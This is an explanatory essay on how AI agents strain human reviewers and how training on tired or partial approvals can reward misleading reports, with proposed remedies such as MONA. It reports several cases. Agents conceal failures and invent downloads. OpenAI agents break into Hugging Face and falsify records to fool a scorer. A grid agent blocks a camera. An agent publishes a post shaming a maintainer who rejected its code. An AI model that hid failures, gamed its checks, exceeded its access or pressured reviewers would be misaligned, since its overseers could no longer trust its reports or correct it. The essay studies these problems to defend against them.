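Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can miss the harm from such actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

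Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the risk evidently wasn't enough to make people careful, although the heaviest users may have both heard of more incidents and faced more prompts. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample doesn't represent developers in general. Most respondents said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding.

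*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly concludes that software practitioners' repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. It also notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a user refuses permission. A refusal can therefore lead to another request, which gives a busy reviewer one more reason to approve.

### From approving steps to watching the work

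Experienced users may be replacing manual approval with interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

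Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, fewer manual approvals needn't mean oversight has collapsed. A developer who ignores 200 routine prompts but stops the agent when it starts editing the wrong module may be using limited attention well.

However, the interruptions are only partial evidence of good oversight. When Anthropic used Claude to classify them, 32% were users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% were responses to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue on their own. These figures don't measure how many dangerous actions users missed. Even in their first sessions, people who stay for 750 may have differed from those who gave up after ten.

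Interruption works best when mistakes are reversible. A user can stop an agent halfway through a bad rewrite and restore the old code, but can't unsend an email the agent has already sent to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its customers' systems were irreversible, but when agents take a very large number of actions, even that small share can include some serious ones.

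Long tasks make step-by-step approval harder to sustain. In the same sample, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Those questions can prevent mistakes, but people have to answer them in addition to reviewing permission prompts.

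### When more time isn't enough

In *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, 2026), Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires people to know what a system can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control how it works, and intervene in time. They find that the builders of the agents they observed concentrate on intervention, for instance by adding a pause button, which is of little use to somebody who can't tell when to press it.

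AI agents can produce a long record for a human to review, even when answering a factual question. Researchers asked a team of five agents which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, and looking up the answer would probably be quicker.

Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a faulty method. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. Its results fell within the permitted margin, and the researchers at first considered the task a success. When they examined the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and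 that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer on another group of flies.

Reviewers may not realise that they have missed something. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose the particular fault. Another hour of the same checks would probably have made them more confident without revealing the defects.

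Better evidence can make a check faster and more reliable. For a task about how flies walk, the laboratory's lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over a couple of seconds. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, so a reviewer can see at a glance whether the analysis has gone badly wrong. But the plot doesn't reveal every error. If an agent moves data between two programming languages that number video frames differently, every label can shift by one frame while the lines still alternate.

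## Whether agents learn to shape what reviewers notice

An agent that shifts every label in a dataset by one video frame has probably just made a mistake, and a reviewer who misses it does so by chance. But a reviewer might also miss an error because training favoured errors that reviewers miss, or because the agent chose one it expected nobody to find.

### Three explanations for one omission

Suppose a coding agent makes 200 changes in a day, and its summary leaves out a test that it skipped. The reviewer reads the summary and approves the work. The agent may have omitted the test because a readable summary of 200 changes has to leave something out. Training may instead have reinforced such summaries, because tired reviewers approved clean ones more often than ones that mentioned problems. Or the agent may have predicted that the reviewer would object to the skipped test and left it out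 for that reason.

The summary reads the same whichever explanation is right. To separate them, researchers would have to change either the agent's training or its beliefs.

| Explanation | Would the omission persist if approvals had never affected training? | Would it persist if the agent believed that somebody would check every test? |
|---|---|---|
| By-product of volume | Yes | Yes |
| Training on tired approvals | Less often | Possibly |
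| A model of the reviewer | Possibly | Less often |

For the training test, developers could train one copy of an agent on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones. For the belief test, they could give two copies opposite beliefs about what the reviewer checks, as Højmark and colleagues did with graders. An agent could fail both tests, since training on approvals might have taught it to model reviewers.

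Mitchell and colleagues suggest some checks that take less work. One is to track whether an agent's style changes, for example by becoming more confident or easier to skim, as its user shows more signs of fatigue. A correlation would be weak evidence by itself, because tasks late in a session may differ from early ones. Another is to compare the agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions, which can reveal that a summary is false but not why.

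An agent that modelled its reviewer might overload that reviewer on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

### How tired approvals could train an agent

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that needs no such planning. An alert reviewer may question a plan and withhold approval, while a tired one may accept any plan that reads fluently. If developers treat approval from either as evidence of success, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Those are easier to approve without thinking, so reviewers pay less attention, and their next approvals give even less information about quality.

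The loop can have a tipping point. In an invented example, alert reviewers approve 80% of candid plans and 50% of glossy ones, while tired reviewers approve 60% of candid plans and 95% of glossy ones. If reviewers are alert 60% of the time, they approve 72% of candid plans and 68% of glossy ones overall, so training favours candid plans. If they are alert only 40% of the time, the rates are 68% and 77%, so training favours glossy plans. The tipping point is where reviewers are alert about 54% of the time. If alertness fell from 60% to 40% and the agent switched from candid to glossy plans, the company would see its approval rate rise from 72% to 77% and might conclude that the agent had improved.

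Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" loop. They argue that it could occur but don't measure it. It can occur only if a company trains on its reviewers' approvals, as Cursor partly does. Most training of coding agents is simulated, so it involves no reviewer who could get tired.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

A well-rested reviewer can give misleading feedback too, if some of the work is out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF when the agent knows everything that happened but the evaluator sees only an observation $o$, such as a log. The evaluator forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about which course of events $s$ produced the log, and judges the work by its expected value:

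$$G_{\mathrm{obs}} = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s),$$

where $G(s)$ is the true value. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it trains the agent to maximise $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

Suppose an installation has failed, and the agent can either report the failure or hide it. A success is worth 1 to the user, a reported failure 0, and a hidden failure −1, because the user will build on software that doesn't work. Successful installations leave no message, so an evaluator who sees no error thinks there is a probability $p$ that the agent has hidden a failure.

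| What the agent does | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the failure | 0 | 0 |
| Hides the failure | −1 | $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$ |

Hiding the failure scores higher whenever $p$ is below one half. With $p = 0.1$ it scores 0.8, although it's the worse outcome for the user. If the agent initially hid 5% of its failures, the RLHF formula given earlier implies that it would hide 21% after training with an optimization strength of 2, and 74% with a strength of 5. The agent doesn't need to know that an evaluator exists, because training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more common.

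Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which a policy looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does, and the evaluator overestimates it by more. Suspicious evaluators can cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which an agent does less useful work to avoid being underestimated. Suppose the agent can prove that an installation succeeded by producing a long log, but the time the user spends reading it lowers the score by 0.3. A success with the log then scores 0.7, which is higher than the silent score of $1-2p$ whenever $p$ exceeds 0.15. With $p = 0.3$, training would therefore teach the agent to hide its failures and to waste the user's attention on its successes.

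They prove that such training can go wrong in only these two ways if each course of events always produces the same observation. An agent that is optimal for the evaluator's score but not for the true value must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal agent that RLHF would not have chosen.

The result depends on evaluators not knowing how the agent behaves. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how often the agent hid failures would discount silence correctly, and the gap would disappear. Real evaluators might learn some of this over time. That would raise $p$ and weaken the incentive to hide failures, but it could strengthen the incentive to produce long logs.

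In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the travel chatbot learned to claim bookings it hadn't made, which fits this theory well. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes invented references in similar terms. Somebody has to check the references to tell a sourced answer from one that merely looks sourced, and preference training usually skips that step because it's expensive. The paper distinguishes this from deception that requires a model to represent the difference between what it believes and what it reports, and its experiments don't test for that kind of deception.

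### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate the few simple tests that people wrote in a pilot study.

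The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 computing students to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, with bonuses for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. In the table, a false approval is a wrong output that an evaluator accepted.

| Task and reward | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after RLHF |
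|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. Readers still used their full three minutes, and students spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong ones misled people far less often.

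A later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), casts doubt on how ordinary this training was. It found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward models never saw the passages. When a model can't find the right answer and its grader can't recognise one, the model can raise its score only by sounding right. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen said the reward models weren't shown the passages because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full text either.

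Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages, a newer model that reasoned before answering, and the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting its reward. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on other parts of the older setup too.

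They repeated only one of the three experiments and used no human evaluators. The programming result remains untested, although the code also cut short about a third of the programming prompts. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the 2024 experiments show how strongly models respond to it under standard training. I read the original study much as Lang and colleagues' theory suggests, as a demonstration of what happens when graders lack the information they need.

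Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had detected flawed code from a sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that such a failure shows that a detector didn't transfer to a new case. The model may still represent the difference internally.

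### Failures that agents don't report

Agents often present failed work as successful even when nobody has encouraged them to. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested agents built on 11 models on 200 tasks, each with an obstacle such as a broken file reader or a document that didn't exist. They counted a report as deceptive if it made the task look more successful than the record of the agent's actions did.

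When the file reader was broken, the agents failed to mention it in 62.5% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the requested document didn't exist online, they invented a file and passed it off as the download 45% of the time. GPT-5 never did this, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI training it specifically against deception, but it still concealed most failures in several other kinds of task.

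Simple error doesn't explain all of this, since one agent logged "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose. Task pressure explains more, because many tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options, which left little room to mention a broken tool. When the researchers removed that demand, unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model, and by 22.5 and 35 percentage points for two others. Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems reduced concealment by 33 to 48 points, but between a quarter and a half of cases remained.

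*DecepEval* (2026) also found, in all three kinds of task it studied, more deception when agents had an incentive to misreport than under neutral conditions. One agent recognised that it couldn't confirm that some login credentials had been revoked, but still reported the job as complete. Honest mistakes shouldn't depend on incentives in this way, but an agent can respond to pressure to finish without considering what its reviewer will check.

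Guo and colleagues suggest that concealment can arise without any aim to deceive. Training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and an error message may be just one line among many, with no penalty for ignoring it. Concealment of this kind looks more like a result of training on approvals than of the agent modeling its reviewer. The study didn't vary what the agents believed about who would check their work, so the results can't show whether that belief mattered.

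False reports also occur outside tests of deception. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted Reddit users' complaints about agents and found that one of the main kinds of failure was agents misrepresenting their actions. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), an agent in a contract negotiation reported "Approved and filed", but the agent leading the team found no record of an approval. The false report could have come from either confusion or dishonesty.

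### Agents that reasoned about their scorer

The clearest evidence of agents acting on a model of their assessor comes from a case where the assessor was an automated scorer rather than a human reviewer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and showed less interest in stealing answers.

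The agents believed the scorer would read the records of their actions to see whether they had solved each task in the intended way. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with these records, and about 7% of the records contained false entries, all of which appeared to be small trials. In every case METR saw, the agents said they meant to fool the automated scorer, "not humans".

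OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the records, so the agents were responding to what they believed about the scorer. In this way, an agent that models its assessor differs from one that merely produces too much to read. The agents' model of the scorer was also incomplete, since they showed little interest in altering their recorded reasoning, which a scorer with full access could also have read.

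Task pressure still played a large part. An estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. Human instruction explains less, because the prompts told agents to use only the intended method. On the message board, however, agents gave one another assignments, which they may have treated as instructions. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

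METR's researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long records, and they warn that these agents made mistakes. The researchers also didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to determine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether agents actively tried to deceive people.

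At least one agent has reportedly reasoned in a similar way about human reviewers. According to URIBurner's summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an Anthropic system card describes the agent doing this while adjusting a result to make a cheated solution "look plausible". This is a second-hand account of a single case, so it shows that such reasoning can occur but not how often.

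### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent publicly attacked a human reviewer who had rejected its code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, closed a code submission from an account called MJ Rathbun. According to a news report listed by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh cited a rule that contributions must come from people. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

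Shambaugh saw the post as an attempt to shame a maintainer into accepting the code. A reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that, without seeing the agent's prompt, nobody could know it had acted alone.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and reported supervising the agent very little, with replies such as "respond how you want". But the file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to back down when it was right. The operator didn't know when that instruction had entered the file, which the agent could edit itself.

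Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Even if nobody directed the post, human instructions could have played a large role, since an agent told to be combative may attack a critic without calculating that this will get its code accepted. The agent's reasoning might show whether it made that calculation, but Shambaugh had only logs of its activity on GitHub, where it had submitted the code.

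## Ways to reduce the pressure on human resources

Matplotlib's rule that contributions must come from people protects its maintainers' time, but it also excludes any good code that agents write. Developers who want to keep using AI systems can change what a system gains by influencing people, change what its score measures, or reduce how much people have to check. All of these remedies have drawbacks, and several move the incentive elsewhere.

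### Cutting the path through a person

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions, rather than the clicks it actually gets. The recommender then gets no extra reward for changing users' opinions, but it still gets more reward for choosing posts that suit their original ones.

The remedy fails if the predictions already include the influence they should leave out. Suppose people click on a tenth furious post mainly because the previous nine made them angry. A model trained on ordinary browsing logs would predict many clicks for furious posts, and the recommender would keep choosing them. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform showed it alone. Ordinary logs record whole sessions, so a platform would probably have to collect this data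 separately.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world *delicate* if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. A *path-specific objective* scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default behaviour. If $a$ is the agent's action, $\bar a$ the default and $Z$ the delicate part, the agent maximises

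$$\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar a})] \quad \text{instead of} \quad \mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)].$$

In the simplest example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person to get the 10 points. A path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. A penalty for pushing would also work here, but nobody could write a penalty for every undesirable change of opinion.

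Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a toy news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. The method slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Interests still drifted, as they did in this simulation even with random recommendations. The method removes a system's incentive to change people, so it keeps them safe only if the changes the system causes without that incentive are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues consider this hard to prove, and give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising.

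Designers also have to estimate what would have happened under the default. Experiments alone can't reveal this more than one step ahead, so designers need a simulator or extra assumptions. The method protects only what designers label as delicate. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues considered it fair for a recommender to build users' loyalty, meaning how often they visit, and loyalty changed about as fast as before. A feed trained this way could leave people's opinions alone and still take up more of their time.

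### Rewarding one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent a reason to tire its reviewer early in a task if that makes a later approval easier to win. The method in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes this incentive by training each action only on its own reward:

$$r(s_i, a_i) = r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

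Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The grader rewarded tests for being correct but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

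In another setting, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then judged them from the rewritten text. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and warned that an English teacher had "very little disposable income". The monitor rarely penalised this. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality in its decisions and scored about as high as is possible without it.

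In the third setting, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and score twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

In the programming and loan experiments, the reward lost under MONA came from behaviour nobody wanted. But MONA can also reduce real performance, because an agent won't learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. *MONA* gives the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that top players at first took for a blunder. For this reason the researchers advised against using the method on the models of January 2025, whose risks they considered limited. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 18 months later, and a developer might weigh the risks differently now.

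MONA can also increase the demand for oversight, since somebody has to judge every step. A developer could train a model to do the judging. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the grid setting. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to cheat, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Training lasted less than 1% as long as in the original experiments, and an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether a learned overseer is safe. Heath points out that such an overseer is itself a proxy, so an agent may learn to exploit it.

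The protection also disappears if approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the loan model then made, the trained model again hid nationality in its summaries. MONA also does nothing to prevent single-step exploits. A flattering reply earns approval immediately, so training an assistant with MONA doesn't reduce its incentive to flatter.

### Changing what the score measures

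A platform can reduce the reward for exploiting impulses by asking people what they want to see. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared feeds that young adults arranged for themselves with a feed that maximised engagement. Their own feeds were less similar to the engagement feed than random orderings were, so ranking by engagement was worse than chance at putting what these users wanted near the top.

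That result is stronger than the one in the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, where users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall. The difference may come from the task, since people arranging a news feed may think about what they ought to read. The curated feeds contained about as much content from the other political side as the engagement feed, so following stated preferences needn't create an echo chamber. But comparing rankings doesn't show whether people would be happier after a month with the feed they asked for. Asking them also takes their time, and training a ranker on their answers would shift the pressure from attention to approval, because the ranker would be rewarded for showing posts that look worthy even if nobody benefits from reading them.

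When an assistant gives advice, its developer can delay the rating until the user knows how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants this way in *RLHS*. A language model played the customer, who might ask for a television with 8K resolution. The simulated customer rated the assistant only after deciding what to buy and seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution. Although the assistant can influence the purchase, the rating can then reflect facts about the product that the assistant can't change.

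The researchers then had 200 real people use either this assistant or one trained on immediate ratings. In the table, a purchase is worth −1 if it fails the customer's requirement and up to 1 if it meets the requirement at the lowest price. Buying nothing is worth 0.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
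| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Decisions people regretted | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the assistants.

Hindsight can help even when it is incomplete. In the earlier example of a failed installation, hiding the failure scored 0.8 with an evaluator who didn't notice it, although its true value was −1. If the failure comes to light before the rating with probability $q$, hiding it scores

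$$0.8(1-q) - q = 0.8 - 1.8q.$$

Reporting the failure scores 0, so hiding it stops paying once $q$ exceeds about 44%.

A television's resolution is much easier to simulate than how a friendship will go after someone follows an assistant's advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture long chains of cause and effect. Waiting for real outcomes would avoid this problem but could delay training by months.

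Hindsight also conflicts with *MONA*, which warns that feedback based on outcomes can reward an agent for tampering with those outcomes over several steps. Hindsight seems better suited to an assistant that gives advice and can't affect what happens next. Judging each step in advance is probably safer for an agent that can edit the logs its evaluator will read.

### Updating the proxy

A proxy that was useful at first can become harmful as conditions change. In the recommender example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, optimising revenue and engagement quality raised total value from 17.6 to 20 and then lowered it to 14.1. They show that designers can avoid the decline by regularly replacing the proxy with one made up of the attributes that currently give people the most value per unit of resource. Near the current state, any increase in that proxy is also a real improvement.

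The best version also requires the system to leave every attribute outside the current proxy unchanged. Each new proxy then combines the attributes that give the most and the least value per unit of resource. In the example, revenue and engagement quality start at 2, and diversity and well-being at 6.78. The first proxy could cover revenue and diversity, which together use about 50 of the 100 units of resource. Their sum is highest when both equal 5, which raises total value to 18.8. A second proxy does the same for engagement quality and well-being, and the total reaches 20, the highest possible, even though neither proxy covers more than two of the four attributes.

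Without the rule about leaving other attributes alone, improvement is guaranteed only under several conditions. The system must be efficient, so that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for a measured one. If it might destroy diversity for almost no gain in revenue, the safest plan in the model is to switch it off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy, and people must remain able to update it. Even then, improvement is no longer guaranteed once too many attributes are tied for the most value per unit of resource.

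Measurement may be the hardest part in practice. The designers in the example left out well-being because it was extremely hard to measure, but they need to know what a little more well-being is worth to choose the next proxy. If they ask users or reviewers, frequent updates take more of those people's time. An agent that could influence the answers could also influence its next objective.

### Rationing and pricing review

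Turan's simulation suggests that a tired reviewer should receive fewer requests, but this helps only if the guard that selects them picks the right ones. The simulated guard could catch every dangerous action only by also escalating nearly every safe one. When Turan ignored fatigue and penalized allowing a forbidden action 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything. A stronger scoring model improved the guard only modestly.

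Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking people to approve only decisions that need human judgement. They also suggest batching, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. A reviewer who sees a database migration and its backup in one batch can notice that the backup would run last, which might not be clear from separate prompts. But a reviewer can miss one bad change in a large batch, and the review can prevent harm only if the agent works on a copy. They argue for these measures but don't test them.

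Where anyone can submit work, an institution can limit or charge for its reviewers' time. Naito proposes a fixed limit on reviewers' hours and a score that estimates how much work each submission will cause:

$$S = \prod_i \max(1, x_i)^{w_i}.$$

Each $x_i$ is a count, such as the number of words or references, divided by the median for the field, and $w_i$ is its weight. With weights of 1, a paper with twice the usual number of words and three times the usual number of references scores 6. Submissions with high scores, and those beyond a person's allowance, take a slower route, so the submitter, whose identity the institution has checked, has to wait longer. Naito prefers this to a fee, because a fee large enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other people.

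Patent offices already charge for some of these features, and applicants change their applications in response. After the European Patent Office introduced higher fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where offices charge for claims but little for length, descriptions have grown longer for two decades. AI makes such rewriting much easier, so any score based on counts will probably become less effective.

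Naito simulated the proposal with assumed growth rates and found that it delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. In most runs this advantage disappeared if the effect on reviewers' workload faded within about six years. The limit protects reviewers' hours, but if demand keeps growing by a fixed percentage a year, either the queue grows without end or reviewers accept an ever smaller share of submissions. No institution has tested the full scheme.

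A company that trains its own agent can deduct points from the agent's reward for each minute of reviewer time it uses. This could also discourage useful explanations. Suppose the agent loses 0.01 points per minute and explaining a risk takes five minutes of a reviewer's time. If the agent loses 1 point when a reviewer discovers a risk it didn't explain, it scores better on average by staying silent when the chance of discovery is below 5%.

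### Testing reviewers and their approvals

Mitchell and colleagues propose testing human review by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer misses some, a company can schedule a break, move that person to other work or offer retraining. Anthropic's study of Claude Code testers found that planted commands can reveal a failure that approval rates don't show, but it didn't test whether regularly planting errors makes reviewers more careful.

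Measuring a reviewer this way takes a fair amount of time. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. For a team that can make 40 twelve-minute checks a day, those 20 tests take up half a day's capacity. They also measure only how well the reviewer catches the kinds of error the company plants. A reviewer who spots every dangerous command could still miss an analysis that used one fruit fly to represent a whole group.

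Audits can show whether past approvals were reliable. A company could check how often it later had to reverse an approved change, and compare changes approved early and late in a session. If it had to reverse the late ones twice as often, it could stop using late approvals for training. This would weaken the feedback loop in which tired reviewers teach an agent to write glossy plans. Mitchell and colleagues argue that training on human preferences can support oversight only if developers audit approvals against independent measures of oversight quality. Such audits are slow, and they miss failures that nobody discovers.

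Other warning signs are easier to collect. Reviewers may be losing concentration if they spend less time on each request while approving just as many. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest a new measure, which is whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Most of their proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, and they test none of them on reviewers of AI agents. They warn that employers could use such data for surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to score well on the measure instead of reviewing carefully, for example by leaving a window open when their employer tracks reading time.

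### Moving checks to machines

Software can take over many checks from people, and sometimes does them better. For example, Anthropic's classifier blocked most of the planted commands that human testers approved. Software can also check whether code passes its tests or whether an agent has changed files outside its folder, which leaves people more time for questions of judgement.

If developers also train the agent on a checker's verdicts, the checker becomes the new proxy. An agent can pass a fixed set of tests by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. *MONA* compares training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because it can favour the violations that the monitor misses. The loan experiment supports this only partly. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model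 still hid nationality. The monitor's penalty therefore didn't teach the model to hide it, but the experiment does show that a monitor can miss a violation entirely. Developers can protect themselves by keeping some checks out of training, like the separate tests that revealed the programming model's bad code.

Formal proofs are much harder to exploit, but people still have to decide what to prove. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, with a valid proof. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Checking one requirement carefully can save thousands of later checks, but a mistake in it affects every program that relies on it.

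Many outputs have no mechanical test of correctness. Naito argues that where a person is accountable for a decision, approving work because an AI checker passed it is empty unless somebody has verified the checker. People who rarely check anything may also lose the skill to do so. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to a 1983 paper on automation by Lisanne Bainbridge, and suggest that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. This maintains their skills but uses some of the time that AI saved.

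### Which resource each remedy protects

A remedy for one human resource can leave another exposed, or increase the demand on it.

| Remedy | Attention | Approval | Oversight capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring clicks by users' original opinions | Removes gains from changing opinions, but not from building habits | No protection against flattery | Little effect |
| MONA | Removes gains from changing people over many steps | Doesn't prevent flattery in a single reply | Removes the incentive to tire reviewers, but every step needs a judgement |
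| Ranking by stated preferences | Reduces the reward for exploiting impulses | Makes users' answers the new target | Little effect |
| Hindsight ratings | Little effect | Reduce the reward for misleading advice | Need reliable outcomes |
| Updating the proxy | Can restore what an earlier proxy neglected | Depends on honest, informed answers | Needs frequent measurement |
| Rationed or priced review | Reduces interruptions | No protection against persuasive requests | Protects it directly |
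| Planted errors and audits | Take up some reviewers' time | Reveal approvals that deserve little trust | Measure it, but also use some of it |
| Automated checks | Reduce interruptions | Shift the target from people to the grader | Save reviewers' time where correctness is easy to define |

Limiting reviewers' hours would do little to stop a chat assistant from flattering its users, and hindsight ratings wouldn't help a maintainer with five hundred submissions to read. Many of the remedies also require careful human judgement, which may already be scarce. These include MONA with human overseers, proxy updates, planted errors and audits. A team with overloaded reviewers would probably do better to begin with automated checks and fewer requests, then use some of the time saved to find out what its reviewers miss.
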